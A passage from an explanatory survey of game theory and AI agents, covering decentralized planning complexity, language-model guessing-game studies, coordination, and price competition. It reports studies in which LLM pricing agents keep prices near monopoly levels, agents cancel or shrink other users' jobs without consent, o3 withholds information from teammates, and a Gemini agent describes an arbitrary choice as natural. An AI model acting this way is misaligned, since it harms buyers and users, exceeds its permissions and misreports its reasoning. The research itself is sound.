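| Steps | Situations to plan for, per agent | Plans per agent | Joint plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
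| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10³⁰⁸ | about 10⁶¹⁶ |

Clever algorithms can skip most of these plans, but none can avoid the explosion in every case, as Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). The problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Zinovi Rabinovich, Claudia Goldman and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed in 2003 that finding a plan guaranteed to be close to the best is also NEXP-hard.

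The agents here want the same thing and may be perfectly rational, so the difficulty comes from having to act on different information rather than from conflict or distrust. Bernstein and colleagues' result holds even if the two agents' observations together reveal everything that matters. If the agents could share those observations instantly and without penalty, they could plan as a single agent in polynomial time. A communication channel may therefore help a team more than better reasoning would.

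### How much worst cases matter

All these results describe the hardest games of a given size, and the games agents meet may be much easier. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed in 2005 that a two-player game with random payoffs usually has an equilibrium in which each player uses only a few actions, so a simple search finds it quickly. Programs have essentially solved a form of poker with an enormous number of situations. Designers can also pick rules that make the calculation easy, as in a second-price auction for a single item. A laptop can instantly solve small games, such as the two-player games in the first section.

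This reply is strong for two agents with a few dozen options each, but random payoffs are a poor model of real encounters, whose payoffs have structure. The difficulty also doesn't come only from rare, exact payoff values. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that slightly perturbing the payoffs at random would not make equilibria easy to find in general, unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient randomised algorithm. The reply is weakest for large groups and for long tasks with private information, where even writing down the game or a plan can be impractical. Developers increasingly want to use AI agents for such work.

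An agent can partly test how hard an equilibrium is to compute by searching for one within the time it has. If it fails, it has little reason to expect that an equally capable partner has succeeded. Even if it succeeds, the partner may have found a different equilibrium.

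## Do present AI agents reason as equals?

The two-thirds guessing game from the first section has a single equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0, but the best guess depends on how deeply the other players reason. A language model's guess is therefore a rough measure of how rational it expects the other players to be, whether they are people or other models.

### Guesses against people and against AIs

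*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the game. Each model answered each of three versions of the question 50 times, for 4,200 trials. The versions differed only in whether they described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you".

Twenty-one of the 28 models guessed lower against AIs than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves. Twelve guessed 0 in both AI versions, and the other nine guessed above 0 in at least one. The table gives the median guesses of some of the models.

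| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim defines self-awareness as the capacity to reason differently about different types of opponent, and so counts the 21 models as self-aware. Kim also concludes that these models rank themselves as more rational than other AIs, and other AIs as more rational than humans.

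Changes in one number are weak evidence for this conclusion. A model could guess lower against AIs simply because it associates computers with logic, without having any view of itself. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is weaker still. Only 8 of the 21 had a lower median guess against "AI models like you" than against other AIs, although 20 had a lower mean. The words "like you" also suggest that everyone will reason alike. Among identical players, 0 is the only guess that nobody could beat by going lower, so a model could choose it without ranking itself above anyone.

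The models may also just remember the game. Kim's prompts give its usual name, "Guess 2/3 of the Average", and decades of writing about it cover both the theoretical answer and how people actually play. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, typically answered 0 even against humans, as if repeating a textbook. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite two other 2026 studies that also suggest this. In one, models did much worse on games with randomly generated payoffs than on famous games. In the other, they kept playing the well-known strategy after a change in payoffs had moved the equilibrium.

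The wording of the prompts is also a problem, because telling a model that its opponents are AIs hints that this should matter. The prompts printed in Kim's paper use the words "other AI models", but the paper elsewhere describes the opponents as "advanced AI models", which would be a much stronger hint. Kim acknowledges that the results are sensitive to the prompt and calls for tests with other wordings.

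### Would zero have won?

The models in this experiment had no real opponents, but their answers show roughly what would have happened if they had played each other. Against "other AI models", the 28 models' mean guesses average 8.6, so the winning number would be about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical guess of 5 is the closest, and the twelve models that guess 0 would lose. Without the seven models that did not clearly distinguish between opponents, the winning number falls to about 3.3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still the closest.

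If the twelve played only each other, their assumption that opponents guess 0 would be nearly right, since their guesses against "AI models like you" average about 0.35. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts its copies less accurately. Its typical guess of 7.5 makes sense only if the copies average about 11, but its own guesses average 6, which would make the winning number 4.

Assuming that other AIs are rational predicts the behavior of some AI opponents well and others poorly. A model told only that its opponents are "AI models" lacks the information to distinguish the two kinds. Assuming rationality in opponents who lack it is the mistake that would have lost a perfect game theorist the prize in Nagel's experiment.

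### Replays of experiments with people

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of guessing games from five earlier studies of people, 50 times each. Each prompt described the human opponents. The models usually guessed lower than the people in the original experiments. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

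A good player should guess below the human average, though, because the winning number is a fraction of that average. The next table therefore adds the winning number for the four 18-player versions that have a human average available.

| Human opponents, and fraction of the average | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
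| Students, one-half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 0.7 |

By this standard, only Llama overestimated people's sophistication in all four games, and Gemini did so in three. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed too high in three games, underestimating people's sophistication. Of the 20 averages in the table, 11 are too low and 9 are too high. Some are very accurate, such as Claude Sonnet 4's in two of the games, which missed the winning number by about 1 and came much closer than the average human player.

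The prompts also stated that each model had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. The experiment therefore shows how models play when told they are among equals, and gives less evidence about what they would assume unprompted. The models did adjust their choices to the kind of opponent they faced. In a game with a fraction of one-half, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 5.4 against people who had scored high on a test of careful thinking and 21.0 against people who had scored low. All five models moved in the expected direction in all five comparisons between groups of opponents.

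Two of the versions had only two players. The lower guess always wins a two-player game, because two-thirds of the average of two numbers is closer to the smaller one. A player can therefore guess 0 without predicting the other player's guess. None of the models' explanations included this reasoning. The models' average guesses against first-year economics students ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. People often miss it too. In the original experiment, only 10 percent of the students and 37 percent of a professional audience chose 0.

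Alekseenko and colleagues checked whether the results depended on a familiar description of the game. They recast it as a television contest in which players put stones into a pot, and the models ranked in broadly the same order. But the arithmetic was unchanged, so a model could still have recognised the game.

### Games built to tell levels apart

Zhang and Sarkar built games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and a player who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 70. The best reply to that is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50 after ten steps.

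They tested four models on this game and three others, against opponents that reasoned from zero to nine steps. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation, and had to work out the depth from them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose the move counted as correct, first with the description and then with past moves.

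| Model | Asking for 50 to 70 | All-pay auction | Demand game | Five-player ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

The models could evidently follow long chains of reasoning about an opponent once the number of steps was clear. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored lowest, was within one level of the right answer in more than 90 percent of trials. It usually got each best response right but stopped one step too soon.

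The collapse in two of the games when models saw only past moves looks much worse, probably in part because of the scoring. In the demand game, two players each ask for a share of 20. If the requests add up to 20 or less, both get what they asked for. If they add up to more, the player with the lower request gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. An opponent that reasons one step asks for 19, and Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the correct reply.

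But under their formula for random variation, this opponent asks for 19 only about 41 percent of the time and often asks for less. Against it, a request of 18 would earn about 5.9 on average, while a request of 15 would earn about 10.5. A model that asked for 15 would be responding well to this opponent but would still be counted as wrong. In the 50-to-70 game, a one-step opponent under the same formula picks its intended number about 96 percent of the time, and the models scored well.

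Models chose correctly more often when their written reasoning included what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 40 percent of trials with such reasoning and 19 percent of trials without it, but it reasoned this way in only 6 percent of trials. This correlation does not show that prompting a model to reason this way would help.

### Working out what an opponent believes

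Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured forecasts directly. They used matching pennies, in which a seeker wants to match and a hider wants to differ. The opponents were programs that update their beliefs by known rules, so the researchers could calculate what each opponent believed about the model and how likely that opponent was to make each move.

When given the opponent's rules, GPT-5.4, the most advanced model in the study, calculated the opponent's odds almost exactly in 96 percent of cases. It had much more trouble when given only the history of play. Asked what the opponent believed about its own next move, it was typically off by about 16 percentage points, while always answering 50 percent would have been off by about 11.

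In another test, the researchers told GPT-5.4 its opponent's true beliefs. It picked the best action in 96.3 percent of decisions with this information and 66.7 percent without it. The difference is large, though the test covered only 54 decisions in each condition. GPT-5.4 could act rationally on a correct belief about its opponent but often failed to form one. Asking it for more detailed reports of the opponent's beliefs, or letting it keep its own notes, did not reliably help.

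Weaker models did badly in live play. Qwen 2.5 72B lost an average of 13 points as seeker and 16 as hider over 50 rounds against an opponent that modelled its learning, whereas choosing each move by coin toss would have broken even on average.

### Changing course during a game

An agent that at first misjudges its partner can recover if it learns from what happens. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that language models do not learn this way. On this account, a model picks a depth of reasoning when it recognises the type of game and keeps that depth for every round.

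Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in 360 combinations of size and other settings. In the repeated game, a public goods game, groups of four played ten rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot paid only 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less each round. Models of every size kept their contributions flat or raised them. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they kept contributing even when Teo told them that a round was the last.

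These results show that the models did not adapt as people do. They are weaker evidence of reasoning at a fixed depth, since anyone who reasons selfishly for even one step should contribute nothing. The results also come from one older family of small models. Teo cites Affonso's 2026 benchmark of 25 models, in which models did defect in the last round of games with a known end.

Even models from the same family can change how they play during a guessing game. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi describe a contest between four Qwen 2.5 models in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). The models guessed numbers from 0 to 200 over five rounds, and the winning number was half the average. Before each round, every model predicted the average. The study is one of the few that compare models' stated beliefs with what their AI opponents did.

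| Round | True average | 1.5B model's prediction | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The models' predictions fell as play went on, so they did revise their beliefs, but too slowly. From the second round on, the two largest models always expected a higher average than the group produced. They underestimated how far their AI opponents would lower their guesses, whereas the models in Kim's experiment that guess 0 would overestimate a mixed group.

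Natarajkumar and colleagues conclude that larger models tracked the average more accurately, but the figures in their table don't support this. The 3B model missed by about 14 on average and the 14B model by about 19. After the first round, the 7B and 14B models did slightly worse than they would have by repeating the previous round's average.

### From beliefs to actions

An accurate belief helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied the internal activity of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, during play. In the main games, a model chose between two actions for many rounds against an opponent that picked its own actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained simple statistical readouts to estimate those probabilities from the model's internal activity, and they call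 this estimate the model's internal belief.

These internal beliefs were usually more accurate than what the models reported when asked, but the models used them poorly. In about 95 percent of games, a best response to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random choice, although its internal belief contained nearly all the information needed to achieve the rest. The models' beliefs also responded less well to new evidence as play continued. By the tenth round, the correlation between their updates and correct Bayesian updates had fallen to less than half its starting value.

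The models' internal "belief" may be only a running count of past moves, since a readout trained on the raw list of those moves did almost as well for an opponent with fixed odds. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing.

That restriction seems to matter a great deal. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) finds that a model starts reasoning with no belief about its opponent's identity, and that both correct identification and the chance of choosing the best action rise as the reasoning proceeds. Reasoning helped the model turn its beliefs into actions even when those beliefs were wrong. The models that Zhang and Sarkar tested could also reason before answering, and their moves almost always matched their stated beliefs when the opponent's depth was known. For newer models that reason in writing, the larger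 weakness therefore seems to be forming accurate beliefs.

### A tournament with real opponents

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, entered models in a contest where success depended on what other entrants did. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. In a match, whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. The obvious plan, an even spread of about 11 trips per state, loses to a plan that gives up one state and puts slightly more trips into the others. That plan loses to one that gives up two states, but giving up more states stops helping after four.

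In the final tournament, 207 entries by people and 207 by 26 models all played each other. People took the first ten places, and their entries won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models' entries. More than a quarter of the models' entries and 7 percent of the people's were of the simplest type, which includes the nearly even split. The models seem to have stopped reasoning too early for these opponents.

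The averages combine models that performed very differently, including some very small ones. An entry could score up to 413 points, and the average was 206.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291 and GPT-5 277, all well above that average but below the winning human entry, which scored 357. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.

People hardly changed their strategies when AI entries joined the tournament, though they may still have views about AI opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports from a paid laboratory experiment that people expect language models to play rationally. In a contest this complicated, a general expectation that opponents are rational does little to help an entrant choose a strategy.

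### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026. The guessing experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the studies of play over several rounds mostly used small or older open models. The most advanced models in the opponent-modelling tests were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and newer models may be better at forecasting.

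A more decisive experiment would have current models from several developers play for points against copies of themselves, each other, people and simple programs. The games would need new rules and randomly drawn payoffs, so that models could not answer from memory of a famous game. Each depth of reasoning should lead to a different move. Recorded human play could replace live human opponents, as in *BehaviorBench* (2026), which pits models against records of people playing the two-thirds game.

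Before every move, each model would give a probability for each action its opponent might take. Researchers could then score how well this forecast matched what the opponent did, and how rational the model's move was given its forecast. They should also compare the move with the best response to the opponent's actual pattern of play, including its mistakes, to avoid the scoring problem in the demand game.

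The researchers would also have to vary the description of the opponent separately from how the opponent plays. Suppose a model playing the 50-to-70 game is told that it faces an AI that reasons nine steps deep, but the opponent always asks for 68. A model that relies on the description will ask for 50 and earn 50, while one that learns from play will soon ask for 66 and earn 90. Over a few dozen rounds, this would show whether a model can correct its assumption that the opponent is equally rational or merely repeats it. Trials with no description would show what the model assumes about its opponent by default.

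## Is the equilibrium they reach a good one?

Accurate forecasts can lead agents to an equilibrium that is stable but poor for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents can each predict that the other will defect, respond optimally by defecting too, and earn 1 each when they could have earned 4 each by cooperating.

### The price of anarchy

In 1999, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring the inefficiency of equilibria by dividing the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest total cost a planner could achieve by telling every agent what to do. Theorists now call this ratio the price of anarchy.

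The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers can reach a town by a wide road that always takes an hour, or by a narrow one that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and every trip lasts an hour. If a planner sent half the drivers each way, those on the narrow road would take half an hour and the others an hour, for an average of three quarters of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3. Nobody is worse off under the plan than in equilibrium, but the plan is unstable, because any driver on the wide road could save about half an hour by switching.

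Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic. The price of anarchy can be much larger when congestion sets in suddenly. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it in equilibrium and takes an hour. Sending about 21 percent of drivers to the wide road would cut the average trip to 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5.

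For games with payoffs instead of costs, we can divide the best possible total by the total in the worst equilibrium. This ratio is 8/2, or 4, in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and 8/6, or 4/3, in the stag hunt. If we use the best equilibrium instead, the ratio is still 4 in the prisoner's dilemma but falls to 1 in the stag hunt. Hunters therefore only need a convention for which equilibrium to play, while agents in a one-round prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the game, such as a mediator.

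Roughgarden showed in 2009 that many of these bounds also apply to the average results of agents with low regret, even if their play never reaches an equilibrium.

### Too many equilibria

Repetition makes both good outcomes and many bad ones possible. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than its punishment level, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as possible.

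Suppose two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma both cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds the first cooperates while the second defects. The first averages 2 per round and the second averages 5. This unfair arrangement is an equilibrium if any departure leads to permanent defection and each round has at least a 75 percent chance of being followed by another. The first agent goes along with it because permanent defection would give it only the punishment level of 1 per round.

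An agent that knows only that its partner is rational and patient can therefore predict very little. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) calls the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory". The theory describes which outcomes agents could sustain but doesn't predict which one a particular pair will reach.

Equilibrium selection is difficult even in a single round of the stag hunt. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if an agent's partner is more than three-quarters likely to do the same, and a cautious agent may doubt this and choose hare. An agent whose estimate of that probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would choose hare three times in four. In larger groups, each agent needs even more confidence in the others. If ten hunters must all take part and they decide independently, each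 of the other nine must be about 97 percent likely to hunt the stag.

Deeper reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to a better equilibrium. Suppose a level-0 hunter chooses at random. A level-1 hunter then expects its partner to hunt stag with probability one-half and picks hare. A level-2 hunter expects hare and also picks it, as does every level above. Hunters from level 2 up predict their partners correctly but still end up in the worse equilibrium.

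### Language models in coordination games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models from the GPT-4 generation play many types of two-player game for ten rounds each. They divided each model's score by the most it could have earned if both players had tried to maximise that score. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where both players prefer the same outcome and 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, but only 0.80 in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes, where players want to match but prefer different options.

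GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it was unforgiving. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. Defecting is the equilibrium strategy when both players know that there are ten rounds, but it lowers their joint payoff. GPT-4 started cooperating again when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player might make mistakes.

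In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4's play lowered even its own score. Each player earned 10 points for matching on its own favourite, 7 for matching on the other's, and nothing for a mismatch. One partner alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so it matched in half the rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating along with its partner.

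When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted correctly from the fifth round on, but it didn't use these predictions when choosing its own move. When they had it predict the partner's move before choosing, it began to alternate from round five. In an experiment with 195 people, participants coordinated more often and scored higher in Battle of the Sexes when GPT-4 predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not change significantly.

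Newer models reason at length before they answer, which can make them worse at coordinating. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested models with unfamiliar partners. In a signalling game called Cat and Dog, a Gemini agent recognised that any convention for communicating with its partner would be arbitrary. It chose one anyway to avoid a penalty of 5, then described its choice as natural. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, coordinated much worse than a Qwen model with 14 billion. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinated worse at higher reasoning effort because they more often assumed a convention that their partners did not share.

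Models can still coordinate well without talking when one answer stands out. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), teams had to divide up a set of goals, and agents sometimes picked the same one. Five of the seven models agreed in the first round on how to settle more than 90 percent of these conflicts. For all seven, teams finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average when the model decided than when the lowest-numbered agent was always favoured. But the two Llama models did worse than a simple greedy program with no language model.

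### Sellers that keep prices high

Agents can also coordinate too well. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied simulated sellers that repeatedly set prices. Their market is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high is the cooperative move. With demand scaled to 100 potential buyers and a production cost of 1 per unit, the payoffs are roughly as follows.

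| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the one-round equilibrium | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92, the monopoly price | 34 | 34 |
| First undercuts at 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

A seller that undercuts gains about 7 once, but if this leads to permanent competition, the seller loses about 12 in every later period. High prices are therefore an equilibrium if sellers value profit in the next period at least 40 percent as much as profit now. Buyers pay about 30 percent more than under competition, and about a fifth fewer of them buy.

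The sellers used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate except through prices. Their profits still ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a while and then gradually returned to the high price.

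Calvano and colleagues found that poor learning did not fully explain the programs' high prices. At the settings they examined most closely, about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and on average a seller could have gained only 0.2 percent by switching to its best response. When the programs had no memory or gave no weight to future profits, threats could not work, and prices were almost competitive. The main practical weakness was slow learning, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

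Language models removed that obstacle. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent knew its costs, saw past prices and its own results, and was told to maximise long-run profit. Under one version of the instructions, prices ended up above the competitive level and profits came close to the monopoly level. When the instructions added that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

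Only about 220 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' written plans expressed a wish to avoid a price war. But when Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with such a sentence, the agent charged about 0.04 more on average. So the agents' high prices come at least partly from reasoning about how a rival would respond, as we would expect of good strategic reasoners.

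In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, well above the competitive 1.47, so the problem had persisted through two years of progress.

How a company deploys a model strongly affects whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues used a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer, so the one-round equilibrium leaves almost no profit. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and posted a new price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Models that saw a summary of their own past profits and periodically set the odds of charging each price moved toward competitive pricing.

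Ordinary learning programs mostly competed in this market too, but whether competition is guaranteed depends on which kind of regret they keep low. In every correlated equilibrium, each seller earns at most one price step above cost, so sellers with low swap regret must end up competing. Low ordinary regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition that also allows high prices, so it doesn't protect buyers.

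*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins in areas with two competitors rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. It also notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, although Calvano and colleagues still found a good deal of it with three or four. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are also harder to maintain when one seller is less patient than the other, because the less patient seller is more tempted to undercut.

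### Where teams of agents lose value

Agents with a common goal have no reason to undercut each other, so a poor result must have another cause. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss when two agents have to share what they know to solve a problem. It compares one model that has all the facts with two copies of the model that have half the facts each and can talk to each other. The "tax" is the single agent's score minus the pair's. The 32 tasks, such as finding a path or putting items in order, were easy for a single agent.

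The weakest of the 11 models succeeded about half as often in pairs as they did alone. More capable models declined less, but even the best did worse in pairs. Performance fell most on path-finding and other spatial tasks, perhaps because one mistaken step spoils the rest of a route.

Sun and colleagues found four habits that were more common in failed conversations. Agents stated facts that neither had been given, didn't ask for what they lacked, didn't combine their two halves of the information before answering, and accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Failure to combine the information was the best predictor of the loss. Hard problems could have caused both the habits and the failures, but instructions aimed at the four habits closed a substantial part of the gap, so the pairs evidently had more ability than they were using.

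Some agents don't share information that a teammate needs. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) set up teams of ten copies of a model. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of them held by others. Sending a piece was free, and every agent was told to maximise the team's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for information, sharing it and submitting tasks.

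| Model | Share of the simple program's result | With all requests answered automatically | With all requests sent automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |

OpenAI's o3 did very well when the system answered requests on its behalf, so it understood the task. Its private reasoning often referred to leverage and bargaining, as if the agents were traders. A bonus for sharing, equal to a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled its output. o3 seems to assume its partners are self-interested when they are not.

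The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In the ordinary version it answered about 95 percent of requests truthfully, but its output fell by two-thirds when the system sent all the requests. Perhaps the number of messages overwhelmed it. Automating one side of a conversation may change how an agent behaves on the other, so the last column doesn't measure only willingness to help. All these models are also much less capable than today's best.

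More recent models have similar trouble when each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message each other.

| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 30% | 64% |
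| Queue for merging code | Share of best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |
| Clinic calendar, facts in one call | Same | 71% | 83% |

About half of the shortfall in the computing task remains even with a coordinator, so that half comes from how hard the task is for these models. The rest comes from dividing the work between agents, and the causes differ from task to task.

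With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that acted at all fell from 82 to 25 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen. Teams of four and eight Claude agents outperformed the coordinator once they had a leader who was told to put the most valuable jobs first.

At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but did not use it. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts had arrived in several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Teams whose agents could not message each other directly succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for teams whose agents could. Clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the team's success rate to 95 percent. The coordinator reached 84 percent without those instructions.

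In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The message with the request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. An agent that did this would have failed even with a perfect theory of its partners. Requiring agents to read their messages before ordering fixed 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent for trying again without that requirement.

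Teams have advantages when work divides well. Paliskara and colleagues point to OpenAI's use of many agents for its Navier–Stokes result, and to a study in which simulated firms staffed by teams were more effective than individual agents, though less aligned. But skill at a task doesn't ensure skill at coordinating. In the survival game of *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best model reached only 17.5 percent on coordination at the hardest setting, about the same as agents trained in the game for a billion steps. The complexity results also show that even ideal teammates may be unable to compute the best joint plan.

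### Best for whom?

A claim that agents reached an "optimal" result is incomplete until we know whose payoffs it includes. High prices, for example, are an excellent outcome for sellers, but if we also count buyers, the best result is for the sellers to fail to cooperate. The methods that help agents out of a prisoner's dilemma, such as recognising copies, shaping a partner's learning or reading its code, could just as easily help them exploit everyone else.

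Some members of a group can lose out even when the group's total rises. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher because it freed the budget for more valuable jobs. Users whose jobs were cancelled would probably not call this good coordination. The total also depends on the values the researchers assigned to each job.

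Economists often use a weaker standard. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets produce such outcomes. But *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that these outcomes are efficient relative to the preferences buyers act on in the market. If AI agents do the buying, efficiency is judged by the agents' choices, which may not match what their users want. Small independent errors would tend to cancel out in a large market, but shared errors, such as a bias among many agents toward one marketplace, could distort prices for everyone. Mistaken choices can also lower prices enough to leave buyers better off overall.

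Bargaining shows how users can lose even if their agents behave perfectly rationally. Suppose two users have 10 to divide. A user may gain by choosing an agent that refuses any share below 6, because an ordinary partner will settle for 4. If both users choose such agents, no division satisfies both and the users get nothing. Both agents followed their goals and judged each other correctly, so the mistake was in the users' choice of goals. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns of a race to the bottom here, because people can set an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's.

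### Would better reasoning about others help?

The evidence so far is mixed. Predicting a partner's move helped GPT-4 coordinate, but longer reasoning led some newer models to imagine conventions, and thinking about a rival's response helped keep prices high. The studies changed different things, so they don't isolate the effect of a more accurate forecast.

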